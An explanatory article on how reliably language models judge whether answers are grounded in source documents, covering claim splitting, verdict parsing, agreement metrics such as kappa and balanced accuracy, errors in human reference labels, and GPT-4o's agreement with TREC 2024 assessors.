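# The reliability of language models as judges of groundedness

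## What a groundedness label is and how a model assigns one

Many systems built on language models answer questions from a document, such as a help article that a company chatbot fetches or a contract that a user pastes in. An answer is grounded if everything it asserts has support in the document. Researchers also use the terms faithfulness, support and attribution, mostly for the same property. A groundedness label records whether an answer, or one sentence or claim within it, is grounded. The label is usually either supported or unsupported, though some schemes add a partial grade.

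People can assign these labels, but reading a long document for every answer is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often prompt a second language model, called the judge, to assign the labels, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. They use the judge's labels to score whole systems, compare models, and sometimes choose training examples for the next model, so a wrong label can affect both evaluation and training.

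### The "according to" test

The first formal definition came from Google. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) named the property Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A sentence s is attributable to a source P if a "generic hearer" would agree, at some chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

Most sentences in an answer cannot be put to that test as written. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked without knowing who he was and when. The full definition therefore applies the test to the sentence's explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but does not depend on the surrounding conversation. In a chat about George Harrison's first solo album, the explicature is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. A sentence with no clear meaning in its context fails without being compared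 with the source. The paraphrase must also be a statement, so the definition does not cover questions.

The test allows inference. A source that gives Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports his age without stating it. How much inference the test allows is less clear. Rashkin and colleagues list a hard case in which the source gives the running times of the three "Lord of the Rings" films and the sentence gives the total for the trilogy. Adding three numbers seems fine, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Careful annotators will disagree about whether to allow that, because the generic hearer is an idealisation and they make different assumptions about what the hearer knows.

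A groundedness label depends on whether the source supports a sentence, regardless of whether the sentence is true. Rashkin and colleagues take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. Suppose the source is a tourist leaflet with a misprint: "The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1899 and is 330 metres tall." The sentence "The tower's frame is iron" should be labelled unsupported because the leaflet does not mention iron, although a fact-checker would mark it true. "The tower opened in 1899" should be labelled supported because it matches the leaflet, although a fact-checker would mark it false (the year was 1889).

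Some tools that report "faithfulness" use a different test. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used the evaluation library DeepEval, whose faithfulness metric penalizes only claims that contradict the context. With retrieved passages, the systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902. Without passages, the score rose to 0.978 because there was no context to contradict, even though an answer with no source cannot pass under AIS.

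### From answer to score

Suppose a user asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is and when it opened. The system fetches the leaflet, and the model replies: "The tower is 330 metres tall. It opened in 1899, and its frame is iron." The leaflet supports only the first two of these three claims.

The pipeline first gives the judge the context, the question and the answer. If it cuts a long context short, or passes along fewer pages than the answering model saw, the judge will reject claims whose support was in the missing text. If it leaves out the question, an answer such as "1899" has no clear meaning.

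The prompt can ask the judge for one verdict on the whole answer or for a verdict on each claim. *Ragas* (2023), an early automated method of this kind, works claim by claim. One prompt asks a model to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements, and another asks whether the context supports each statement. The splitting step can introduce errors. Suppose the model keeps "It opened in 1899, and its frame is iron" as one statement. The judge finds 1899 in the leaflet and may pass the whole statement on that evidence alone. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that multipart claims repeatedly passed on partial evidence. A model can also split too finely. If it adds trivial statements such as "the tower has a height", the share of supported claims goes up although the answer is no better, an effect that *Optimizing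 Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes from earlier research.

Splitting text into claims sometimes introduces errors. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a fact-checking method for veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 randomly chosen segments that found problems in 11. Some of the resulting claims had changed in meaning, and others still combined several facts or contained an unresolved pronoun. Correcting the bad splits changed the scores by an average of only 0.006 across the 120 segments. This suggests that splitting errors have little effect on the scores, but the result comes from one pipeline in one field.

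A judge can make errors in both directions if it checks whether a claim is true instead of whether the source supports it. A large model's training data will have covered the Eiffel Tower thoroughly. A judge that draws on it may label the iron frame grounded because it is true, even though the source doesn't mention it, and label 1899 ungrounded because it is false, even though the source gives that date. Prompt writers try to prevent these errors. One prompt in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Google benchmark of answers written from long documents, forbids the use of world knowledge unless it is "truly trivial".

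The judge then generates its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. Separate software has to convert the resulting text into a label, and this step has caused some very large errors.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, had a judge grade a small model's answers to trivia questions. The first run recorded 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones, which is implausibly high accuracy for a model of that size. Their parser had searched each verdict for the word CORRECT, which also appears in INCORRECT. A parser that searches groundedness verdicts for "supported" would likewise match "unsupported" and count every rejection as a pass. If most answers really are supported, the inflated result may look plausible enough that nobody notices the error.

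Sometimes the software finds no verdict in the model's output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare pairs of answers and got no readable verdict about 24% of the time, because the output hit the length limit first. Forcing the output into a fixed structure with a verdict field brought the failures close to zero. Ayyagari attributes them to a repetition loop triggered by the study's minimal reasoning budget, so 24% is not a typical rate. But failures also occur in ordinary checking of claims against evidence. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), a Qwen model almost never gave an invalid response, while 6.5% to 14% of observations for a Llama model contained at least one, depending on the dataset and on whether the prompt asked for codes or written labels.

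A pipeline's handling of unreadable verdicts matters as much as their number. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran debates between judges about which of two answers was better, and their code counted an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. They had not stored the raw outputs, so they could not tell how much of the result came from this fallback. A groundedness pipeline that falls back to "supported" would record unreadable verdicts as passes without any warning. *JudgeSense* (2026) is more careful. It sorts every call into a verdict, a refusal or a malformed output, keeps the raw text of malformed outputs, and never rounds them to the nearest label. It also counts refusals separately, since a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent if "refused" were treated as just another label.

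Last, the pipeline combines the verdicts into a score. Say the judge has labelled all three claims about the tower correctly. *Ragas* uses the share of claims supported,

F = |V| / |S|,

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the judge passed. The answer scores 2/3, or 0.67. Rashkin and colleagues instead fail the whole output if any span of it lacks support, a rule that FACTS Grounding shares. Under that rule the same answer, with the same three verdicts, is simply unsupported. Over many answers the gap can become enormous. If a model writes answers of ten claims each and every answer contains one unsupported claim, the first rule gives it 0.90 and the second gives it zero.

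Neither rule is right in every case. A share indicates how much of the text to trust, but one invented dosage in a medical summary can matter more than nine supported sentences. A model may also get a higher share by writing fewer facts. *FActScore* (2023), which splits text into "atomic facts" and computes the same kind of share, has this problem because it measures precision and not recall. If the model had written only "The tower is 330 metres tall", it would have scored 1.0 while ignoring half the question.

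The strict rule has a different weakness: judging errors accumulate as answers get longer. Suppose a judge passes 97% of supported claims. If an answer contains ten claims, all supported, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 0.74. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims would therefore wrongly reject about 26% of such answers. Errors within one answer probably cluster, which would lower that rate somewhat.

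Some schemes also let the judge answer "unsure", and the score then depends on how that answer is counted. If the judge is unsure about the iron frame, the answer scores 0.67 when "unsure" counts as zero, 0.83 when it counts as half, and 1.0 when the pipeline drops the claim. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes how the score can be inflated when a judge returns only "yes" and "unsure", and how there can be nothing left to score when it returns only "unsure".

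### Comparing the judge with people

Evaluating the labels requires comparing them with human labels for the same answers. Here is a hypothetical comparison on 100 answers.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: supported | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| People: unsupported | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The nine supported answers that the judge rejects are false rejections, and the five unsupported answers in the left-hand column are false passes. Sensitivity is the share of supported answers that the judge passes, 81/90 or 0.90. Specificity is the share of unsupported answers that it rejects, 5/10 or 0.50. Accuracy, the share of all labels that match, is 0.86 even though the judge misses half of the unsupported answers.

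A program that prints "supported" every time, without reading anything, matches people on 90 answers out of 100. Its accuracy of 0.90 is higher than that of the model it replaces, even though the program is useless as a judge.

This happens with real judges too. In one test by Jacovi and colleagues, where more than four-fifths of the responses were supported, GPT-4o with one prompt reached an accuracy of 83.7% while passing 98.4% of the unsupported responses. Its sensitivity was 98.6% and its specificity 1.6%, which average to 50.1%, about the same as random guessing.

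That average is called balanced accuracy. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes it as the chance that the classifier correctly labels an item picked at random from a randomly chosen class.

| Measure | Formula | Judge in the table | Always "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | matching labels / all labels | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
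| Macro-F1 | (F1 for supported + F1 for unsupported) / 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D_o / D_e | 0.34 | −0.05 |

The F1 score for a class is twice the number of times the judge used the label correctly, divided by the sum of the number of times the judge used it and the number of times people did. For "supported" that is 162/176, or 0.92, and for "unsupported" it is 10/24, or 0.42. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Papers also use "macro-F1" for a second formula, which averages precision and recall separately over the classes and then combines the averages. Both formulas give 0.67 on this table, but Opitz reports that they can differ by as much as 0.5, so "macro-F1" is slightly ambiguous when the formula isn't given.

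Two raters will agree fairly often by chance, and kappa corrects for this. Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.86, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random, which is 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.788. Kappa is the agreement above chance, p_o − p_e, divided by the maximum possible, 1 − p_e. The correction can be severe when one label is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that if one label makes up 95% of the data, two raters will agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

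Alpha uses disagreement instead. D_o is the observed disagreement, 0.14. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (176 supported, 24 unsupported) differ, which is 0.212. With two raters and two labels, alpha is very close to kappa. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer alpha because it also handles more raters, missing labels and graded scales, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one.

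All of these except balanced accuracy depend on how many of the answers happen to be supported. Take the same judge, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.50, and change only the test set:

| Share of answers supported | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 98% | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

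The judge has not changed, but its accuracy rises and its kappa falls by two-thirds. Kappa values from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper from Meta, argue on these grounds that developers should choose judges by balanced accuracy. They have a further reason. If a share g of a model's answers is truly supported, the judge will pass a share equal to

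sensitivity × g + (1 − specificity) × (1 − g).

The judge above passes 86% of answers from a model with 90% of its answers supported, and 82% from a model with 80% supported, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to four. The gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.40 here. Balanced accuracy is J rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference between models.

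Collot and colleagues tested this in 100,000 simulated scenarios with three candidate judges each. In 75.2% of scenarios, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulated judges' error rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were very inaccurate, and the margins may be different among the better judges that people choose between in practice.

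Balanced accuracy is a good default, but it gives false passes and false rejections equal weight. Someone who wants clean training data may care far more about false passes, which is a reason to report sensitivity and specificity as well. Balanced accuracy also requires treating one set of labels as the truth. Collot and colleagues dismiss kappa and alpha partly because correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known, but with groundedness the truth is often just what some annotators decided. Kappa and alpha are still meaningful when two annotators disagree and neither is the reference, whereas sensitivity is not.

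### Repeating a label and getting it right

Suppose we ask a judge ten times whether the leaflet supports "The tower's frame is iron", and it draws on its training data and returns "supported" every time. The judge is perfectly reliable on this item in the sense that its answers are consistent, but all ten are wrong because the leaflet doesn't support the claim.

A judge is reliable if it gives the same label when it sees the same item again, and valid if the label is right. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity. A majority vote over repeated runs can cancel out random errors, but it will repeat a systematic one. High reliability doesn't guarantee correct labels, but low reliability limits how many can be correct.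 A judge that splits six to four on an item is right in at most six of the ten runs.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, a question closely related to groundedness. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit changed only the claim's wording or layout, which should not affect the verdict. When a small edit made the claim broader or more confident, enough to change the correct verdict, they changed theirs only 31.9% of the time.

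The second figure depends partly on the cut-off Chen and colleagues chose. They asked for graded scores and compared the judges at cut-offs where at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. A more sensitive cut-off would have caught more of the real changes but raised more false alarms. All seven judges were better at detecting that a claim now covered more cases than at detecting that it had lost a hedge or gained a "consistently". Turning a source's "may improve" into "improves" is a very common way for an answer to be ungrounded, and a judge can pass such an answer on every run. The researchers used human annotators to decide which edits changed the correct verdict, because using a model would have meant testing models against themselves.

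## How reliable the human labels are

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but annotators overlook unsupported details and disagree about how much a reader may infer. Even a judge that labelled every answer correctly would be marked wrong wherever the human label was wrong.

### How people produce the labels

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a large and widely used set of human labels. It covers nearly 18,000 answers that six models wrote from web passages, business listings or news articles. The annotators, hired through a vendor at $25 an hour, all had a degree in English, communications or a related field. Each annotator saw the source and six answers on one page, and marked every stretch of text that conflicted with the source or added something to it. Two people labelled each answer independently, and a third review followed if their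 labels differed considerably.

Smaller projects often rely on experts. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 11 graduate students and machine learning engineers to label 660 summaries. Half of them had published on hallucination, the field's usual word for unsupported content. When they selected text, their labelling tool highlighted the source sentences closest to it in meaning. When a dataset has labels from both crowd workers and experts, researchers tend to trust the experts. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) notes that people who use SummEval, a set of summaries rated by both groups, use only the expert ratings.

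Researchers usually run a pilot before the main labelling. For *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), 17 annotators labelled a trial batch, and the researchers rewrote the guidelines to address the errors and disagreements. Three people then labelled each answer, and a word counted as hallucinated if at least two marked it. In the FaithBench pilot, many annotators could not follow the terminology of European sports, so Bao and colleagues removed the passages that caused trouble. This makes the remaining labels more dependable, but FaithBench does not measure how a judge handles the removed passages.

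### How often annotators agree

The two RAGTruth annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans, before correcting for chance. About 43% of the answers contained a hallucination, so two annotators labelling at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.83 for whole answers.

Most other projects report lower agreement. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, it was between 0.39 and 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports 0.46. The researchers had picked answers that shared few words with a human-written answer, and so were more likely to be wrong. In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024), five annotators labelled each answer,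 with an alpha of 0.60. Their majority vote still matched the researchers' own labels 90% of the time, so a panel's vote can be fairly dependable even when its members often disagree.

Even careful annotators can get a low kappa if they give nearly every item the same label. The two annotators in *ragR* (2026) agreed on at least 95.3% of items in every comparison, but kappa for faithfulness and a related measure fell as low as 0.60 in some experiments because they had judged nearly every statement supported. In one experiment, one annotator passed all 30 statements and the other passed 29, which gives a kappa of zero.

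None of these figures can detect an error that every annotator missed.

### Errors that annotators miss

Such errors seem to be common. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers that raised the number of hallucinated spans from 86 to 865. Part of that rise could come from stricter rules or from marking shorter spans, and one bad answer can contain many hallucinated spans. In their own re-annotation of 2,675 answers, Yu and colleagues found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as in the original labels. This increase is smaller, but still large for a dataset that researchers use as a reference.

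Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, found the same problem in DeFacto, a set of summaries with written explanations of their errors. They took 1,150 DeFacto summaries labelled inconsistent with the source and 500 labelled consistent, and rewrote the explanations as lists of separate errors. They then prompted GPT-4o to propose as many further errors as it could, accepting that many would be false alarms, and reviewed the proposals themselves to remove the bad ones.

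The number of errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 supposedly consistent summaries, 128 contained at least one error. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had expected more human annotation to find little, since people had produced the original labels. It's also easier to check a proposed error than to notice one in a fluent summary.

To test the procedure, two people separately reviewed the errors GPT-4o had proposed in 150 summaries. They agreed on 87.7% of the proposals, with a kappa of 0.73. This is good agreement on whether a proposed error is real, but it doesn't measure how many errors GPT-4o missed, because both reviewers worked from the same list.

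The reviewers could also neither confirm nor reject some proposals, so the researchers dropped 181 summaries. One of these said that the astronaut Chris Hadfield "left" the International Space Station, while the source said that "the time came for his departure". It is hard to tell from the source's wording whether he left.

### Labels for whole summaries

Many datasets have only one human label for each summary. Under the strict rule, a single unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unsupported, but an annotator who finds eight supported sentences and one unsupported one may still pass the summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested for this on four benchmarks in *Averaging Bias*.

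Five open-weight models labeled every sentence in each summary 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported). Each summary then received two scores, the minimum of its labels and their mean. The minimum applies the strict rule, since a single 0 makes it 0, while the mean gives partial credit. If annotators follow the strict rule and the models are accurate enough, the minimum should correlate better with the human label than the mean does.

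The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five models on two benchmarks, AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlations on AggreFact-Other were 0.24 for the mean and 0.19 for the minimum, and on HaluEval they were 0.47 and 0.39. On the other two benchmarks, the mean correlated better for three of the five models.

Model errors could also explain this, because they affect the minimum more than the mean. If a model wrongly rejects one sentence out of eight, the minimum drops to 0 while the mean falls by only an eighth. Zhang and colleagues calculated how high a model's error rate per sentence would have to be for such errors alone to reverse the order. The limit was 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other. On HaluEval and DiverSumm, no error rate below 50% would reverse it. They then labelled a sample of sentences by hand and found that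 every model's error rate was below the limit.

The evidence is weaker than it looks on both of the benchmarks with the clearest results. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sampled "sentences" were fragments with no clear claim, so the error rates, including the worst model's 28.6%, are based on only 28 sentences. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT as the annotator for HaluEval. If that is right, HaluEval's labels are little evidence of how people behave.

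The more direct evidence comes from summaries labelled "faithful" that contained at least one sentence all five models had rejected. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm and 40% in AggreFact-Other. A reviewer confirmed that 10 of 13 rejected sentences were unsupported in AggreFact-CNN, 5 of 10 in DiverSumm and 22 of 28 in AggreFact-Other. The reviewer did not see the models' verdicts but was given only sentences that all five had rejected, which may have been a hint. Even so, it seems clear that some summaries labelled faithful contain errors.

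Annotators may have missed the bad sentence, although "averaging" suggests that they noticed it and forgave it. A hurried reader is more likely to spot a bad sentence in a summary that has four of them than in a summary that has one, so oversight alone would also make human labels track the mean. In either case the labels are too lenient, and a strict judge will be marked wrong for correct rejections.

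Labelling each sentence separately should help, but it may not remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets where people had labelled single sentences, splitting each sentence into smaller claims. The human label again correlated better with the mean of the claims' scores than with the minimum, for every model on both datasets.

### Disagreement about what counts as support

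Annotators can also differ about whether the source supports a sentence when nobody has overlooked anything. FaithBench has two labels for such cases besides "consistent" and "unwanted". A "benign" hallucination is not in the source, but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, so a reader would accept it. The label "questionable" applies when the answer may depend on whom you ask.

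Agreement falls when the borderline categories are included. Alpha was 0.75 for the "consistent" and "unwanted" labels, 0.68 with "benign" merged into "consistent", and 0.58 with "questionable" added as a third class. Bao and colleagues describe agreement on the two borderline categories as low. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was as low as 0. They then discussed their disagreements in a second round, which raised agreement considerably. The discussion probably corrected many careless errors, but it may also have persuaded some annotators to give in to the others, although the instructions encouraged them to stand by their judgments.

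FaithBench is harder than ordinary data because Bao and colleagues chose passages with summaries that automatic detectors had disagreed on. Results can also change a lot depending on which kinds of hallucination are counted. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained one, and the model ranked fourth of ten. When all three kinds of hallucination counted, the figure rose to 84% and the model ranked seventh.

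Datasets differ in how they label statements that are true but unsupported by the source, such as "The tower's frame is iron", which the leaflet doesn't mention. RAGTruth's rules count this sentence as a hallucination and add a tag to show that it may be true. FaithBench would probably label it benign, and Bao and colleagues count benign cases as consistent when they score detectors. A judge that rejects the sentence would therefore be right on RAGTruth but probably wrong on FaithBench. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this conflict by leaving out both borderline categories when it scores judges on FaithBench.

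Ding and colleagues give these cases a separate label, "Out-Dependent", which applies when the document implies a sentence only in combination with outside knowledge. In their example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters. Only a reader who knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket will find that supported. An annotator applying the "generic hearer" test has to guess whether the hearer knows this.

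Ding and colleagues labelled about 9% of 2,044 summary sentences Out-Dependent and under 1% ambiguous in their wording. Most borderline cases in summaries therefore seem to depend on whether outside knowledge counts, which a rule in the guidelines can settle in advance. Without such a rule, even a unanimous label can be doubtful. For example, every FaithBench annotator accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage mentioned only the prize's 46th year.

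### Separating wrong labels from ambiguous ones

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to measure both problems at once on 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including RAGTruth. Their annotators needed about four minutes per claim, so checking every claim against its document would have taken too long, and they used models to find suspicious labels instead.

Four models judged every claim, and at least one disagreed with the human label on 40% of the claims. GPT-4o-mini then used three separate prompts to assess the dissenting model's reasoning for completeness, logic and soundness. People reviewed only the 344 cases that passed all three checks.

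Five of the researchers reviewed these cases, two to a case. Each answered whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. If both found nothing debatable, the original label counted as wrong when they both judged the reasoning correct, and the model counted as wrong when they both judged it incorrect. All other cases counted as ambiguous.

The two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of cases at first, but the models had selected these cases for being contentious, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary claims. After a second look to remove slips, 159 cases were ambiguous. Of the 185 cases with a clear answer, the human label was wrong in 117 and the model was wrong in 68. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the whole collection and ambiguous cases 9.1%.

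Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks. An earlier filter had discarded about 42% of the statements as unverifiable or unclear, and they had balanced the sample between supported and unsupported claims. They also read only the claims that the models had flagged, so they will have missed some wrong labels.

They then corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous cases, with their original labels, into a separate set called GrayFacts. The remaining cases form the clean set, ClearFacts. The table gives macro-F1 (multiplied by 100) for the top five of the nine models they ranked.

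| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, scored higher than o1 on the original data. On the cleaned data, it scored lower than o1 and two other reasoning models.

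The GrayFacts scores are far worse than random guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks have different conventions for ambiguous cases, but the selection procedure probably explains more of the result. A case is in GrayFacts only because at least one strong model rejected its label with convincing reasoning, so other strong models will tend to reject that label too. MiniCheck is less like these models and does less badly. For the same reason, removing these cases was bound to help models that resemble the four detectors, and some of MiniCheck's fall may come from this rather than from the corrected labels.

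### Models that help to correct the labels

This circularity affects any clean-up in which people review only the labels a model has flagged. Suppose a test set has 100 wrong labels, and the model makes the same mistake as the annotators on 40 of them. It flags the other 60, and reviewers correct them. The 40 shared mistakes stay in the test set, where they count as correct answers for the model and as errors for any judge that gets them right.

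Seo and colleagues left their four detectors out of the ranking, which removes the most obvious conflict. But o1 comes from the same company as two of the detectors, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Llama 3.3 70B is closely related to a third.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues used GPT-4o to propose errors for the reference list and to match each model's findings to that list, and GPT-4o was also one of the models they tested. It still scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.59 against 0.67 when prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Any bias is more likely to show in the kinds of error that the list lacks. Of 150 errors that GPT-4o missed in the test, 102 were true facts absent from the source. When annotators replaced facts of this kind with false ones, the detection rate was 88.1%. Because GPT-4o helped to complete the reference list, the list probably has too few true but unsupported facts,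 which a groundedness judge is supposed to catch.

A partial remedy is to check some of the labels that the model did not flag. Yu and colleagues used a model to pick out 1,546 RAGTruth answers for review. They also inspected 70 of the other answers at random and found more than 98% correctly labelled, so at most one was wrong. That is reassuring, but a sample of 70 can't rule out a true error rate of several per cent.

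### The highest score a judge could reach

Wrong labels limit the score a judge can get. If 6.7% of labels are wrong, as in the collection that Seo and colleagues checked, a perfect judge scores 93.3% accuracy. If the labels on the ambiguous 9.1% are random, its accuracy drops by about another 4.6 points, to roughly 89%. The limit can be much lower for one class. Of the 500 DeFacto summaries labelled consistent, 128 were flawed, so a judge that rejected exactly those would appear to have wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the set.

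It is tempting to estimate the ceiling from agreement between annotators. If two people are each right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If annotators make errors independently, RAGTruth's 91.8% agreement implies that each is right about 96% of the time (a = 0.957), so a perfect judge would match a single annotator at that rate. But the re-annotations suggest that annotators often miss the same things, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. If so, a perfect judge would score below 96%, and any judge that scores higher than a perfect one must be repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

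All this assumes that each sentence has a correct label. If it does, more careful annotation will raise the highest agreement a judge can reach with human labels, but it won't help when the sentence is ambiguous. If seven in ten careful readers would call a sentence grounded, no judge can agree with more than seven of them, however many times people relabel it. Researchers can either narrow the definition of groundedness until readers agree or record how readers split in the label itself.

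It is unclear how much disagreement is of this second kind. In the study by Seo and colleagues, 46% of the reviewed cases were ambiguous. Yu and colleagues also had two authors review cases that a model had flagged, and under 0.5% remained in dispute after discussion. The two studies used different data and also gave reviewers different tasks. Yu and colleagues applied a strict source-only rule and tried to settle on a label through discussion, while Seo and colleagues asked every reviewer whether anything was debatable. Annotators probably report far more ambiguity when the form lets them record it.

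Many researchers drop the ambiguous cases, which raises every judge's score. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped about 11% of their summaries for this reason. A judge in use still has to label ambiguous answers, and its score on the other 89% of the summaries doesn't show how well it will label them.

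## How often judges agree with people

Researchers have found that judges match human groundedness labels on about 50% to 95% of items. Much of that range probably comes from how they set up their studies. Some gave the judge three or five grades instead of two, some used harder answers, and some balanced their samples so that half of the claims were unsupported.

### GPT-4o against human assessors at TREC 2024

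The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly comparison of search systems. TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) asked systems to search a large collection of web passages and write answers that cite them. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's labels for these answers with those of trained NIST assessors.

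The study covered 45 systems and 36 topics from Bing search logs, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. GPT-4o and human assessors read one answer sentence at a time with the first passage it cited, then chose full support, partial support or no support. Checking only the first citation kept the cost down, but it made the labels a narrower measure than groundedness, because a sentence whose evidence was in its second citation could still get "no support".

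For 22 topics, the assessors labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch, without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For the other 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label for each of 4,165 sentences and could keep or change it, which Thakur and colleagues call post-editing. These are the results from scratch:

| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor: none | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
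| Assessor: partial | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Assessor: full | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |
| Total | 18.0% | 35.9% | 46.1% | 100% |

The labels match in the three diagonal cells, which add up to 56%. The totals give a chance agreement of 0.347 × 0.180 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.408 × 0.461 = 0.339, so

κ = (0.560 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339) = 0.33.

Thakur and colleagues describe the agreement as good, but a kappa of 0.33 seems too low for that. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. It gave a higher label than they did for 31% of the sentences and a lower one for 13%.

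Many of the disagreements involve the middle grade, "partial support". One answer said that as Swift matured she became "less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices". The cited passage quotes a source who says that after a breakup Swift is "way less naive", but doesn't mention choosing partners more carefully. The assessor chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o looks right here, since the instructions reserve "no support" for passages that support no part of the sentence.

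If partial support counts as unsupported, as under the strict rule, agreement rises to 74% and kappa to 0.47. GPT-4o then has a sensitivity of 74.5% and a specificity of 73.5%. It did much worse at finding sentences with no support at all, identifying only 39% of those the assessors put in that category.

### Why the rankings of systems still match

Thakur and colleagues also used the labels to score each system, counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the average score over the sentences that cite something, and weighted recall is the average over all sentences. They compared the rankings from GPT-4o and the assessors using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.88 means that 94% of pairs are in the same order in both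 rankings.

| | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match exactly | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
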